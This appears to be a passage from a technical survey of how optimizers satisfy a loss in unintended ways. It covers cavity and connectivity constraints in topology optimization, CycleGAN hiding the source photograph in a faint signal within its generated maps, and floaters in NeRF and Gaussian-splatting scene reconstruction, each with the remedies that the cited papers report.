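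They also write that nobody can generally tell in advance whether the rule will change a design a lot or a little. Their two tests aren't directly comparable, however, because they set a to 10 for the load-bearing part and 100 for the other. In the calculation above, a channel has to be ten times as wide at a = 10 as at a = 100 to reach the same temperature, so the first test was stricter about narrow openings. The columns also don't prove that a small hole would have been a worse choice in that design. The rule applied throughout the search, so the program never had a finished plate design to edit, and a small hole in the plates might have reduced performance by even less than 0.1%.

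### Channels wide enough for powder

The check in *Lattice Structure Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (Xing, Liu and Lu, 2026) accounts for the width of an opening. The program first thickens the solid material by three voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels, so a channel six voxels wide or less closes and doesn't count as an opening. It then searches inward from the outside through the remaining voids and penalizes any it can't reach.

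They also closed a different loophole. Their parts consist of one small cell repeated many times. A void that touches the edge of its cell looks open when the cell is on its own, but the neighboring copy may wall it off in the finished part, so they test a block of repeated cells.

The penalty misses isolated voids narrower than the limit, because thickening the solid erases them too. Xing and colleagues found no such voids in their final designs and argue that they bring too little benefit to form. The thickening also works only within horizontal slices, so a horizontal slot one voxel tall and seven or more wide would pass unless the program's separate filter on feature size prevented it.

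### Links that hold a part together

To find loose islands, a program can send the imaginary heat through the solid material instead of the voids. Cominelli, Pozzi and Braghin (2026), in *Topology optimization of pentamode metamaterials for underwater acoustics*, designed solids that carry sound as a liquid does, so they must resist compression but shear easily. When the only goal was low shear stiffness, the program joined heavy blocks with blurred hinges of intermediate density that nobody could manufacture. The researchers then fed heat into one side of each cell, drew it out at the opposite side, and minimized the temperature needed to drive it across, while limiting shear stiffness to 1% of the target resistance to compression. The new designs had clearly defined hinges.

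This rule does favor wider links, because doubling a link's width halves its resistance to heat flow. The shear limit favors thinner ones, and Cominelli and colleagues found that adjusting it controls how thick the links become. The heat rule in *Shaping freeform nanophotonic devices with geometric neural parameterization* (2025), a paper on devices that steer light, doesn't favor thickening connections that already meet the requirement, because the program sets the gradient to zero there.

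*Constrained Allen-Cahn phase-field topology optimization of flexoelectric devices* (2026) measures attachment with an eigenvalue, much as the graph Laplacian does for sets of points. In the basic version, the smallest eigenvalue is zero if any piece is unattached to the anchor. A very thin link raises it only slightly, so requiring a value well above zero forces links to have some thickness.

De Weer, Cool and Deckers (2025), in *Continuation strategies to mitigate convergence to low-performing local optima in topology optimization*, simulated gravity to detect loose pieces in beams and sound-blocking panels. A piece held up only by nearly empty elements sags a long way under its own weight, so they limited the sag. A minority of the designs still had disconnected regions, with intermediate-density material in some beams. That material let the program tune a beam's ratio of stiffness to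 mass, and so its resonance. A final penalty on intermediate densities solved the problem for the cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. They skipped this step for the panels to save computing time. Enforcing full connection in the panels would slightly reduce the sound insulation of some of the best designs.

A connection rule based on distance ignores thickness. In *Investigating the Interplay of Parameterization and Optimizer in Gradient-Free Topology Optimization*, Westra, Olarte Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) add up the shortest gaps that must be closed to join all the pieces to one another, to the support and to the load. The total is zero as soon as everything touches, even at a single point. Thin links are still a poor choice in their problem because the objective is stiffness. Among single horizontal beams, compliance (lower is stiffer) ranged from just under 500 for thin ones to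 about 0.5 for the thickest allowed.

The rest of the score therefore matters as much as the rule. In the vessel example, every extra pixel of width added to the loss. In a beam, extra width along the path of the load adds enough stiffness to justify the material. Widening a link to an island that carries no load does not, and widening the opening of a cavity usually makes the part less stiff.

Yin, Li and Lin (2026), in *Explicit topology control in isogeometric topology optimization using persistent homology*, found that adding material to join an island to the rest of the part tended to create useless branches away from the main load path, which then needed cleaning up. They now let their program remove islands but not join them, which rules out such branches.

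The program is designed to eliminate an enclosed cavity by either filling it or opening its wall, whichever takes the smaller change in density. Suppose elements above a density of 0.5 count as solid, the weakest point in the cavity's wall has a density of 0.6, and the emptiest point inside has a density of 0.1. Opening the wall takes a change of 0.1 and filling the cavity takes 0.4, so the program cuts a tunnel to the outside. This avoids filling a large void only to satisfy a rule, but the two densities don't indicate how wide the tunnel will be.

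A small change can also be what the designer wanted. In *Persistent homology-based explicit topological control for 2D topology optimization with MMA*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) limit the number of holes in flat parts to make them simpler to manufacture, and their program removes the smallest holes first. This is an easy way to lower the count, but small holes are probably also the ones a manufacturer would most like to remove. Reducing the limit from six holes to one raised a cantilever's compliance from 15.9 to 17.5. Another design met its limit but kept some nearly useless material. When the researchers froze the holes and let the program continue, it removed that material and lowered compliance from 17.4 to 17.3.

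### Shadows cast by scattered points

Wang, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Neural Shadow Art*, train a neural network to design sculptures that cast chosen shadows. For each point in space, the network gives an occupancy f between 0 and 1, and points above 0.5 become solid. To estimate whether the sculpture blocks a ray of light, the program samples n points along the ray and calculates

O = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

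The target for O is 1 where the shadow should be dark and 0 elsewhere. A single solid point on the ray makes O equal 1, and so do several floating specks. Points that aren't solid can also bring O close to 1. If 64 points on a ray each have an occupancy of 0.1, O is 0.999. But none of them exceeds 0.5, so the finished sculpture would have nothing there and cast no shadow.

A loss that pushes every occupancy toward 0 or 1 discourages the faint points. To discourage the specks, Wang and colleagues add a cohesion loss, which sums the squared changes in occupancy between neighboring points on a ray. A solid stretch with empty space on both sides has two changes, from 0 to 1 and back, while three separate specks have six. When they left out the cohesion loss, the sculpture came out in multiple layers. They 3D-printed several sculptures designed with all the losses, and the shadows closely matched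 the simulations.

The cohesion loss doesn't favor thickness, because a solid stretch has two changes whether it is one point long or thirty. Another loss rewards using less material. The cohesion loss also compares points only along the same ray, so it can't guarantee that the sculpture is one piece.

### Minimum member size

The usual remedy for thin links is a minimum member size, the smallest width that any solid part may have. Engineers wanted this limit because programs that designed flexible mechanisms often joined two pieces at the corner of a single element. In the simulation, the shared corner transmits force and turns freely, like a perfect hinge, but a real part would have almost no material there.

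*Imposing minimum and maximum member size, minimum cavity size* (Fernández, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses an approach that eliminated these hinges. The program makes three versions of each design, one slightly thinned, one as drawn and one slightly thickened, and improves whichever performs worst. A corner hinge vanishes from the thinned version, so the mechanism stops working. Very small holes close in the thickened version, so the approach sets a minimum size for voids too. A designer could also apply a cavity rule to the thickened version, so that a hole that had closed would no longer satisfy the rule. Other methods, including the one in *Hyperparameter-free minimum-lengthscale constraints for topology optimization* (2025), constrain narrow solids and narrow voids directly.

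These limits have drawbacks. The approach with three versions generally requires more simulation at every step, and a minimum member size may make a part less stiff for its weight. In an example from *On Topology optimization with elliptical masks and honeycomb tessellation* (2019), allowing much thinner members reduced strain energy, another measure of how far a part gives way, by about 2%, from 1075.9 to 1055.9. Some combinations of weight limit and minimum size have no solution. A minimum can also rule out thin features that the part needs, such as the hinges in the underwater materials.

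Designers sometimes also set a maximum thickness, for example to reduce temperature differences during printing. Fernández and colleagues found that their program could meet this limit simply by putting many small round holes in members that would otherwise be too thick. Raising the minimum hole size reduces the number of holes, but it also makes inner corners rounder, which can make the part perform worse. The researchers instead required a minimum gap between solid members, which left fewer and larger openings without rounding the corners further.

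## Image translation that hides the original picture in the output

Image-to-image translation turns one kind of picture into another, such as an aerial photograph into a street map. The simplest way to train a network for this is to show it matched pairs, but many tasks have none. For example, nobody took a color photograph of the river scene that Monet painted in 1873. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two unmatched collections of pictures. It relies on the structural constraint that translating a picture and then translating it back should return the original. The edit that satisfies this constraint but violates its intent is invisible to the naked eye, unlike a thin bridge or a small hole.

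### Translating there and back

CycleGAN trains two translation networks together, G to turn photographs into maps and F to turn maps into photographs. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real pictures from generated ones. If the map discriminator D is trained to score real maps 1 and generated maps 0, G's realism loss for a photograph x is (D(G(x)) − 1)². F has a similar loss for the photographs it generates.

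Realism alone doesn't tie a map to its photograph. Zhu and colleagues point out that a network could shuffle the pairings, so that every photograph gets a convincing map of somewhere else, and the maps as a set would look just as realistic. They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here y is a map, E is the average over the training pictures, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences between pixels. The full loss is the two realism losses plus λ × L_cyc, with λ = 10.

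Zhu and colleagues compare this to translating a sentence from English to French and back. The hope is that F can recover the photograph only if G draws the right roads, buildings and parks in the right places. The cycle loss is meant to ensure that the map depicts the photographed place.

### Roof details in a plain gray area

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tried it on new photographs. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was solid gray there, but the photograph that CycleGAN reconstructed from the map had the same dots in the same places. They saw this with nearly every photograph, and also when they trained on other kinds of pictures. When they boosted the map's contrast, fine patterns appeared in areas that had looked blank. Steganography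 is the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the case in its collection.

Adding random noise to a generated map changed the photograph reconstructed from it. Averaged over 50 photographs, the effect was already near its maximum with noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes little from one pixel to the next, had far less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a weak, fine-grained signal and not in the visible roads and buildings.

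In another test, they made two edited photographs by pasting a tree onto a grass field, in a different place each time. G turned each photograph into a map, and they subtracted the original map from each to get the changes caused by the trees, Δ′ and Δ″. When they added both changes to the original map, F turned the result into a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artifacts. Scaling either change up or down altered the reconstruction roughly in proportion. The encoding is therefore nearly linear for small changes, meaning that the effects of separate changes add up. However, adding Δ′ to an entirely different map didn't always produce a tree, so Δ′ isn't a universal code for trees.

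The change from a single tree extended far beyond the tree, so a low-penalty edit need not be confined to one place. Unlike a thin bridge, which changes a few pixels a lot, this signal changes many pixels so slightly that it barely affects the discriminator's score. F still drew the tree when the researchers masked the distant pixels, so those pixels weren't essential in this case.

### Many photographs for one map

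Chu and colleagues attribute the signal to a mismatch in information between photographs and maps. Photographs that differ only in roof color or the position of trees can have the same correct map, so F can't determine from an ordinary map which photograph it came from. The cycle loss penalizes any difference between F's reconstruction and the original photograph, and G can avoid this penalty only by putting the missing information somewhere in the map.

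Suppose, for example, that half the roofs have a brightness of 0.8 and half 0.4, and the map draws both in the same gray. The best F can do is give every roof a single value between these two, which leaves an average error of 0.2. With λ at 10, that adds 2 to the loss per roof pixel. If G makes the gray one level lighter for bright roofs, F can learn to return the right brightness, which removes this penalty.

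In the vessel example, raising the penalty weight past 5 made no further difference. Here, raising λ gives the hidden signal a greater advantage, because the penalty for an ordinary map grows, reaching 20 at a λ of 100. There is also no intended way to satisfy the constraint exactly, since no ordinary map lets F reproduce every photograph without error.

A map stored as a color image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. If each number can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the map can carry about 39 kilobytes of hidden data, enough for a compressed photograph of the same size.

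A map can also contain information that a satellite image lacks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, consider maps with printed place names. A CycleGAN can turn such a map into a normal-looking satellite image and then restore the correct town names from it. They argue that it can do this only by hiding the names in the image.

However, a mismatch may not be necessary. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another performing the same actions, a task where every picture has exactly one counterpart. Its reconstructions were still much more sensitive to faint noise (a score of 6.5) than those of a version trained to withstand noise (1.1). This is indirect evidence that CycleGAN can learn to hide a signal even when an ordinary translation would pass the check.

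Bashkirova and colleagues also show that passing the check is weak evidence of an accurate translation. In one street scene, CycleGAN labeled a car as part building and part tree, yet reconstructed the car perfectly.

### The parallel with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a very different output. To make one for F, Chu and colleagues picked a target photograph x\*, started from an unrelated map, and used gradient descent to find a map y that minimized ‖F(y) − x\*‖. This worked from almost any starting map, and the altered map looked identical to the starting one.

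The cycle loss ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ has nearly the same form as the objective for making an adversarial example. The main difference is that gradient descent adjusts the weights of G, which produces the maps, rather than adjusting a single map directly. Training G to lower this loss therefore amounts to training it to make adversarial examples for F.

Training also adjusts F to lower the same loss, whereas the target of an ordinary attack stays fixed. This makes F easier to steer. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank as training went on. This leaves CycleGAN especially vulnerable to outsiders, who could make F produce a photograph of their choice by faintly changing a map.

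### Adding noise or another channel

An obvious fix is to destroy the hidden signal during training, which Bashkirova and colleagues did by adding random noise to each generated map before reconstruction. They also tried an extra discriminator, trained to tell a picture from its reconstruction when given the two in random order.

To estimate how much information was hidden, they replaced every color in a generated map with the nearest color that real maps use, which erases faint variations. They measured how much the reconstruction error rose. The table gives this increase and the overlap between the generated and correct maps (1 is perfect), for aerial photographs and for video-game street scenes, where the "map" labels each object.

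| Training method | Street scenes: error increase | Street scenes: overlap | Aerial photographs: error increase | Aerial photographs: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 0.157 | 21.8 | 0.175 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 0.167 | 12.3 | 0.187 |
| With extra discriminator | 11.4 | 0.169 | 7.5 | 0.184 |
| Matched pairs | not measured | 0.337 | not measured | 0.234 |

The fixes reduced the measure of hidden information by 44 to 67%, but the overlap rose by only about 0.01. This offers only slight support for Chu and colleagues' suggestion that preventing hidden signals might force the networks to learn more meaningful translations. Noise makes it harder to hide the original picture in the output, but it gives G no information about which buildings to draw.

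Lowering the weights on the cycle penalty also reduces the reward for hiding the original picture. But when Bashkirova and colleagues lowered them for street scenes from 10 to 5 and 3 without adding a defense, the translations became unreliable.

Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's usual three color channels. It could store missing details such as roof color, so that G would have less need to hide them in the visible picture. They left this for future work.

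StegoGAN uses a similar idea. When it turns a map into a satellite image, a small network scores each internal feature from 0 to 1, with higher scores for features that correspond less to anything in satellite images. StegoGAN leaves high-scoring features, such as place names, out of the generated image and adds them back when it reconstructs the map. It also adds faint noise to the image to disrupt any signal still hidden there. The network could get around the constraint by sending everything through this separate route, so Wu and colleagues add a penalty that keeps most scores near zero. They mainly want to stop networks from inventing place names on maps or tumors in brain scans, and their method did this better than the alternatives they tested.

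### Wrinkles that disappear and return

Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, found the same problem in StarGAN, a program that changes features of a face. When they used it to add eyeglasses to a portrait, the wrinkles and moles disappeared, but almost all of these details came back when they used it to remove the glasses. The hidden signal also interfered with later edits. When they tried to make a different change to the edited face, the program tended to return the original portrait instead.

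Gao and colleagues first tried corrupting the hidden signal during training. Flipping the edited picture, changing its colors, and rotating, shifting or resizing it didn't solve the problem. This makes sense for a flip, since a mirrored signal still contains all its information. Random noise does destroy information, and it helped somewhat, but the faces still lacked fine detail. Another possible fix is to require the program to return the input exactly when the requested edit changes nothing, but they note that this makes the program leave faces unchanged when a user asks for a real edit.

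The researchers' own program, HifaFace, reduces the need for the hidden signal. It uses a wavelet transform to separate fine features from coarse ones, then sends the fine ones directly from the early layers of the generator to the late ones. A second discriminator checks that the result contains realistic fine detail. To measure hidden information, the researchers ran an edit that changes nothing and compared its output with the face reconstructed from it. The difference was 0.021 for HifaFace, 0.049 without the direct route and 0.122 for the attempt with noise. The measure isn't a reliable guide to quality, however, since RelGAN, an earlier program that they criticize for losing detail, scored 0.024.

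The direct route suits faces because wrinkles belong in the edited picture. For maps, it could put roof dots where they don't belong, so a separate channel makes more sense.

### After CycleGAN

Several later methods avoid the round trip. *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) calls the round trip's assumption of one-to-one correspondence "sometimes too restrictive." Its method, CUT, trains the network so that each patch of the output resembles the corresponding patch of the input more than it resembles other patches. The network doesn't have to make the original recoverable, which removes the incentive Chu and colleagues described for hiding it in the output.

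The leading image editors now learn mostly from large sets of matched pairs, according to *Bootstrap Your Generator* (Tewel, Atzmon and colleagues, 2026). *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (Kumari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses neither pairs nor a cycle loss. Instead, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, checks whether the edit succeeded and everything else stayed the same. The editor learns from gradients that pass through this model. This training doesn't require the editor to hide a copy of the original, but it may leave room for other adversarial signals. Chu and colleagues warned about any loss that feeds one network's output into another. Kumari and colleagues add a second loss that keeps the pictures realistic, which may limit the problem.

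Cycle consistency is still used, however. *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* (2024) combines it with a newer kind of image generator, and *HorizonWeaver* (2026) uses it to edit driving scenes. According to *Virtual staining for 3D X-ray histology of bone implants* (2025), CycleGAN remains the most widely used method that doesn't need matched image pairs for virtual staining, which simulates the appearance of dyed tissue.

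*UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network for both directions and keeps the cycle loss. For maps made from aerial photographs, its FID was 74.5, compared with 82.6 for CUT and 382.6 for CycleGAN. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones (lower is better), so it can't show whether a particular map contains a hidden copy of its photograph. The information mismatch is the same as in 2017, and the cycle loss still rewards exact reconstruction, so hidden signals may well persist. Repeating the test with three levels of noise on the generated maps would help settle the question.

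Tewel and colleagues also use a cycle loss, in an editor that follows written instructions, and their tests show a simpler way to satisfy it. A frozen image generator normally guides the editor toward the requested change. When they removed the losses that provide this guidance, the editor returned its input almost unchanged, which makes the original easy to recover. Its score for preserving the original rose from 7.6 to 9.8, while its score for making the requested edit fell from 8.3 to 0.6.

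## 3D scene reconstruction that puts false geometry in front of the cameras

Scene reconstruction turns photographs of one place, taken from known positions, into a 3D model that people can view from new positions. As with CycleGAN, the check compares pictures, and here each photograph should match the model seen from the same camera position. The intent is a correct shape, since a wrong one will usually look wrong from new positions.

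### Fitting a scene to photographs

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, gives every point in space a color and a density, which determines how much light the point blocks. The color can depend on the viewing direction because shiny surfaces look different from different sides. To predict a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and samples points along it. If the points have opacities α₁, α₂ and so on from front to back, and colors c₁, c₂ and so on, the predicted color is

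C = Σ αᵢ cᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁).

The product is the fraction of light that gets past the points in front. The loss is typically the squared difference between C and the real pixel's color, and gradient descent adjusts the densities and colors to reduce it. The original NeRF stored them in a neural network. Many later versions use grids, which train faster.

3D Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft ellipsoids called Gaussians, each with its own position, size, orientation, opacity and color. The program projects them onto the image and blends them with the same formula. This is fast enough for real-time use, and *Not All Directions Are Flat* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) describes it as the mainstream approach. During training, the program splits or copies Gaussians where the loss has a steep slope, a step called densification, and deletes those that are nearly transparent.

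### False scenes that match every photograph

*NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) shows that matching the photographs doesn't determine the shape. Suppose the real object is a bulldozer and the model contains only an opaque sphere. The model reproduces a photograph exactly if, for each pixel, the point where the pixel's ray hits the sphere has the right color when seen from that direction. Two cameras can see different colors at the same point because they view it from different directions. The paper calls this the shape-radiance ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues trained a NeRF on 50 synthetic images of a bulldozer, with its shape fixed as such a sphere. It matched the training images very well but failed from new camera positions.

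An ordinary NeRF usually avoids this solution. The sphere needs colors that change sharply with viewing direction, whereas a real surface looks much the same from nearby directions. NeRF's network receives the viewing direction in a late layer and only in coarse form, so it can't easily represent sharp changes. To test this explanation, Zhang, Riegler and colleagues built a network that treats direction and position alike. They measured how closely its pictures matched real photographs using PSNR, a score in decibels (dB) where higher is better and a gain of 1 dB means about a fifth less squared error. For positions beyond the range of the training cameras, PSNR on one scene fell from 28.4 dB with NeRF to 21.7 dB with the new network.

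This protection doesn't rule out every false scene. Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Mip-NeRF 360*, point out that a NeRF could reproduce all the photographs by placing a textured plane, like a picture card, right in front of each camera. Each point on a card needs only one color, so the coarse treatment of direction doesn't prevent this. Each card would also barely block the other cameras' views. If the cameras have a 60-degree field of view, a card 0.01 units from its camera needs to be only about 0.012 units wide. In a 1,000-pixel-wide photograph taken from 2 units away, that card would be 5 pixels wide, if it appeared at all.

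Real programs rarely produce complete cards, but they often produce something similar in part of the image. Barron and colleagues describe two common artifacts. Floaters are small, disconnected patches of density that help match some of the photographs but look like blurry clouds from other viewpoints. In background collapse, distant surfaces turn into semi-transparent clouds close to the camera.

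In the vessel example, the thin bridge had a lower loss than the full one. Here, the true scene and the cards can both bring the loss to about zero, so the loss alone doesn't explain why gradient descent produces false geometry. *Floaters No More* (Philip and Deschaintre, 2023) proposes that this happens because false geometry near the camera takes fewer training steps to build than the true scene.

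### Too many samples near the camera

Rays spread out as they leave the camera, so if the samples along each ray are evenly spaced, the number in a given volume decreases with the square of the distance. A small region 0.1 units from the camera therefore gets 100 times as many samples as a region of the same size 1 unit away.

The main subject has the advantage that many cameras see it. Philip and Deschaintre add up the contributions of all the cameras to get the approximate sampling density at a point p:

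ρ(p) ≈ Σ vᵢ(p) / dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance from camera i to p, and vᵢ(p) is 1 if p is in that camera's field of view and 0 otherwise. With 50 cameras, each 1 unit from the subject, the density at the subject is 50. A point 0.1 units in front of one camera and out of view of the other 49 has a density of 100.

Each sample passes a gradient to the part of the model that stores its density and color. In a simple grid, this gradient changes the values at the eight corners of the surrounding cell. Early in training, the gradients in a region tend to point the same way, such as toward making a gray area redder, so they add up. Density and color therefore change much faster near the camera than at the true surface. *Pixel-GS* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the argument by saying that the region near the camera finishes training first and then blocks the training of whatever is behind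 it.

In 3D scene reconstruction, the geometry of the rays concentrates the gradient, whereas with persistent homology the loss formula concentrated it on a few pixels.

### Scaling the gradient by distance

To correct this, Philip and Deschaintre propose multiplying the gradient at each sample by min(1, d²), where d is the sample's distance from the camera. At 0.1 units the factor is 0.01, which cancels the hundredfold excess. At 1 unit and beyond, the gradient is unchanged. The method assumes that the subject is about 1 unit away. If it isn't, d² can be divided by the square of the typical distance.

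Scaling the gradients is a good test of the diagnosis because it leaves the loss unchanged. False geometry in front of the cameras would still give a low loss, and scaling changes only how quickly the model can build it. In a test scene with a table, density built up near the camera early in training without scaling, and some of it never went away. With scaling, the table took shape early and no such density appeared. Multiplying by d² without the upper limit of 1 made the gradients far from the camera too strong, so the table first formed in the background and the model only partly recovered.

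They added the scaling to four programs that store scenes in different ways. The table gives each program's PSNR without and with scaling, measured on photographs it hadn't trained on.

| Program | How it stores the scene | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensoRF | Factored grid | 26.92 → 27.13 | 25.84 → 26.19 |
| DVGOv2 | Plain grid | 25.84 → 25.91 | 27.77 → 28.03 |
| Instant NGP | Compressed grid | 30.94 → 31.22 | 29.67 → 29.92 |
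| Mip-NeRF 360 | Neural network | 24.79 → 24.75 | 26.61 → 26.62 |

The scores improve only slightly, although the pictures and depth maps show clearly fewer floaters for all four programs. Philip and Deschaintre explain that a floater affects the scores only if it is visible in a test photograph, which may be rare. Floaters are more likely to show when a test camera is slightly farther from the scene than the training cameras. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly pictures and videos. Philip and Deschaintre call the sampling imbalance a possible root cause and acknowledge that some floaters have other origins, which their method doesn't address.

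Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a related imbalance in Gaussian splatting, which doesn't sample points along rays. A Gaussian near the camera covers a large part of the image and has a large gradient, so densification keeps adding Gaussians around it. The researchers reduce this gradient according to distance from the camera, which suppresses nearby floaters.

### Remedies that hide or discourage floaters

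Other remedies don't depend on knowing why the false geometry forms. Mip-NeRF 360 adds a distortion loss, which is smallest when everything that contributes to a pixel is at the same depth. Its main term is

Σ wᵢ wⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ|,

where the sum covers every pair of intervals along a ray, wᵢ is the share of the color that interval i contributes, and sᵢ is its distance on a scale from 0 to 1. If a cloud at 0.1 and a wall at 0.9 each contribute half of a pixel's color, the term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Removing the cloud reduces it to 0. But making the cloud fully opaque does too, because the wall then contributes nothing. The loss discourages semi-transparent clouds, but it has no objection to an opaque picture card.

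When Barron and colleagues removed this loss, floaters returned, but PSNR on a scene with a bicycle improved slightly, from 24.37 to 24.41. Anyone choosing a method by PSNR would have no reason to keep the loss.

The distortion loss also has side effects. Philip and Deschaintre object that it can cause problems with semi-transparent surfaces, which need partial density. They still got the best Mip-NeRF 360 reconstructions by combining it with their scaling, because the scenes in that test are mostly solid. In Gaussian splatting, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *StableGS* that this kind of loss can make stray Gaussians more opaque, as expected from the calculation above. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-Frequency First* that a similar loss sometimes erased fine detail without removing the floaters.

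A near plane is a simpler remedy. The program starts each ray some distance from the camera, so nothing can form in the space it skips. Someone has to choose that distance for each scene. Background collapse can still occur if the distance is too short, and if it's too long, the program misses real objects and has to reproduce their colors with false geometry farther away. When the photos include both close-ups and distant shots, one distance may not work for all of them.

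People still use near planes to hide floaters after training. *GRay* (2026), a paper on rendering Gaussians quickly, used near planes in its videos at distances from 0.65 to 5.00, depending on the scene. The planes raised PSNR only slightly in the two scenes the paper mentions, from 26.91 to 26.93 and from 21.89 to 21.94.

Another option is to delete floaters during training. *TIDI-GS* (2026) looks for Gaussians that contribute to few photographs or are far from their neighbors. Real fine details can share these traits, so the method includes safeguards against deleting them.

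### When there are only a few photographs

Floaters are especially common when a program has only a few photographs. A Gaussian that only one camera sees can match that camera's photograph at many different depths. *DOC-GS* (2026) describes the typical result as a dense set of faint Gaussians in the empty space in front of the real surface.

This is also a case of overfitting. Yoon and Kim trained a standard Gaussian splatting program on three photographs per scene. After about 3,000 steps, the loss on new photographs began to rise while the training loss kept falling. PSNR on new photographs peaked at 19.89 and ended at 19.68. They attribute the decline to colors that depend on viewing direction, which also make the false sphere possible. Freezing these colors for part of the training and resetting them once improved the average final PSNR from 19.74 to 19.90. The small gain suggests color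 is only part of the problem.

More photographs help because a Gaussian at the wrong depth has to match more views. Patle, Girgaonkar and colleagues (2025) found in *AD-GS* that their method's advantage over standard Gaussian splatting shrank as the number of photographs grew. But extra cameras help less with density right in front of a lens, because few other cameras can see it.

### Competing explanations

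Patle and colleagues attribute floaters mainly to uncontrolled densification. When the program splits a large Gaussian, it places the two new ones at random within the old one's extent, and some land in the wrong place. Training then changes their colors to match the photographs instead of removing them, and further splitting can add more around them. Their method alternates between 100 steps of rapid growth and 100 steps of slow growth. In the slow phase, it deletes faint Gaussians more aggressively and adds losses that favor smooth depth and agreement between two separately trained models.

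Their own tests suggest that the added losses matter more than the growth schedule. With three photographs per scene, their full method scored 0.699 on SSIM, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images. It scored 0.688 without alternating growth, and 0.644 with alternating growth but without the alternating losses. Standard Gaussian splatting scored 0.632. However, Wang, Ren and colleagues found some independent evidence that densification plays a role, since more floaters appeared when they halved the threshold for adding Gaussians.

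Wang, Zhou and colleagues instead point to Gaussians that shrink too quickly. In their tests, the average Gaussian's size dropped sharply in the first 5,000 steps. They argue that a Gaussian smaller than the spacing between pixels at its depth gets too little information to correct its position. To test this, they added noise to the Gaussians' starting sizes in a reconstruction of a model ship. PSNR on the training photographs hardly changed (33.94 to 34.02), but on new photographs it fell from 29.74 to 27.53. Enlarging the affected Gaussians raised PSNR on new photographs to 29.73.

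This supports the idea that errors in small Gaussians can survive training, at least when the starting model is poor. But on a kitchen scene with an accurate starting model, the remedy lowered PSNR on new photographs from 32.03 to 31.23. A fuller version, which adjusts the enlargement for each Gaussian to preserve detail, gained 1.68 dB on the paper's own set of low-quality scenes.

Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that gradient descent can fail to remove a floater because its gradients cancel out. Suppose two rays pass through a gray floater, one with a dark background of 0.2 and the other with a bright background of 0.8, and the loss is the sum of the absolute errors. Making the floater lighter reduces the error on one ray as much as it increases the error on the other, so the loss has a slope of zero for any color between 0.2 and 0.8. If the floater is a single Gaussian, making it more transparent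 still reduces the loss, with a slope of 0.6. But if it consists of ten Gaussians with an opacity of 0.5, making one of them more transparent mostly exposes the other nine, and the slope for each is only 0.6 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.001.

Their remedy compares the depths the model gives for the same spot in two photographs. A floater that distorts the depth in one view usually doesn't cover that spot in the other. The comparison assumes that nothing is translucent, so glass bottles came out as opaque solids until the researchers gave each Gaussian a second opacity value. The method raised the PSNR of the program they built on from 30.51 to 31.11 on indoor scenes and left it at 26.71 on outdoor ones.

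### Sharp minima and disagreement between photographs

Another explanation is that false geometry is a sharp minimum, a solution where a small change in the model greatly increases the loss. Seo, Hyun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Sparse-View 3DGS Generalization via Flat Minima Optimization* that false geometry matches the photographs only if each Gaussian is in exactly the right place. At each training step, they randomly shift some of the Gaussians, moving larger ones farther, calculate the gradient with the Gaussians shifted, and apply it to the original positions.

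Yoon and Kim found that the direction of the shift matters. For each Gaussian, they average the gradient over all the photographs, then split the current photograph's gradient into a part parallel to this average, which is common to the photographs, and a perpendicular part, which differs between them. Large parallel shifts made the results worse than standard Gaussian splatting, while perpendicular shifts of the same size did not. This fits the picture-card account, in which false geometry matches one photograph but is not supported by the others. But at the best setting the difference was small, with a PSNR of 20.71 for perpendicular shifts and 20.62 for parallel ones.

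The table shows PSNR for three of these methods on LLFF, a standard set of eight scenes, with three training photographs per scene.

| Method | Tested by | Standard Gaussian splatting | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating growth | Patle and colleagues | 18.90 | 20.06 |
| Random shifts | Seo and colleagues | 19.22 | 20.88 |
| Random shifts | Yoon and Kim | 19.74 | 20.16 |
| Perpendicular shifts and other changes | Yoon and Kim | 19.74 | 20.84 |

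Random shifts gained 1.66 dB in the original paper but 0.42 dB in the later comparison. The standard program's score also varies by 0.84 dB between papers, partly because they don't all use the same image size and training settings. The ranking can depend on the scenes too. With 12 photographs per scene on the Mip-NeRF 360 dataset, Seo and colleagues' method scored 19.50, below the 19.74 of DropGaussian, an earlier method that randomly leaves out Gaussians during training.

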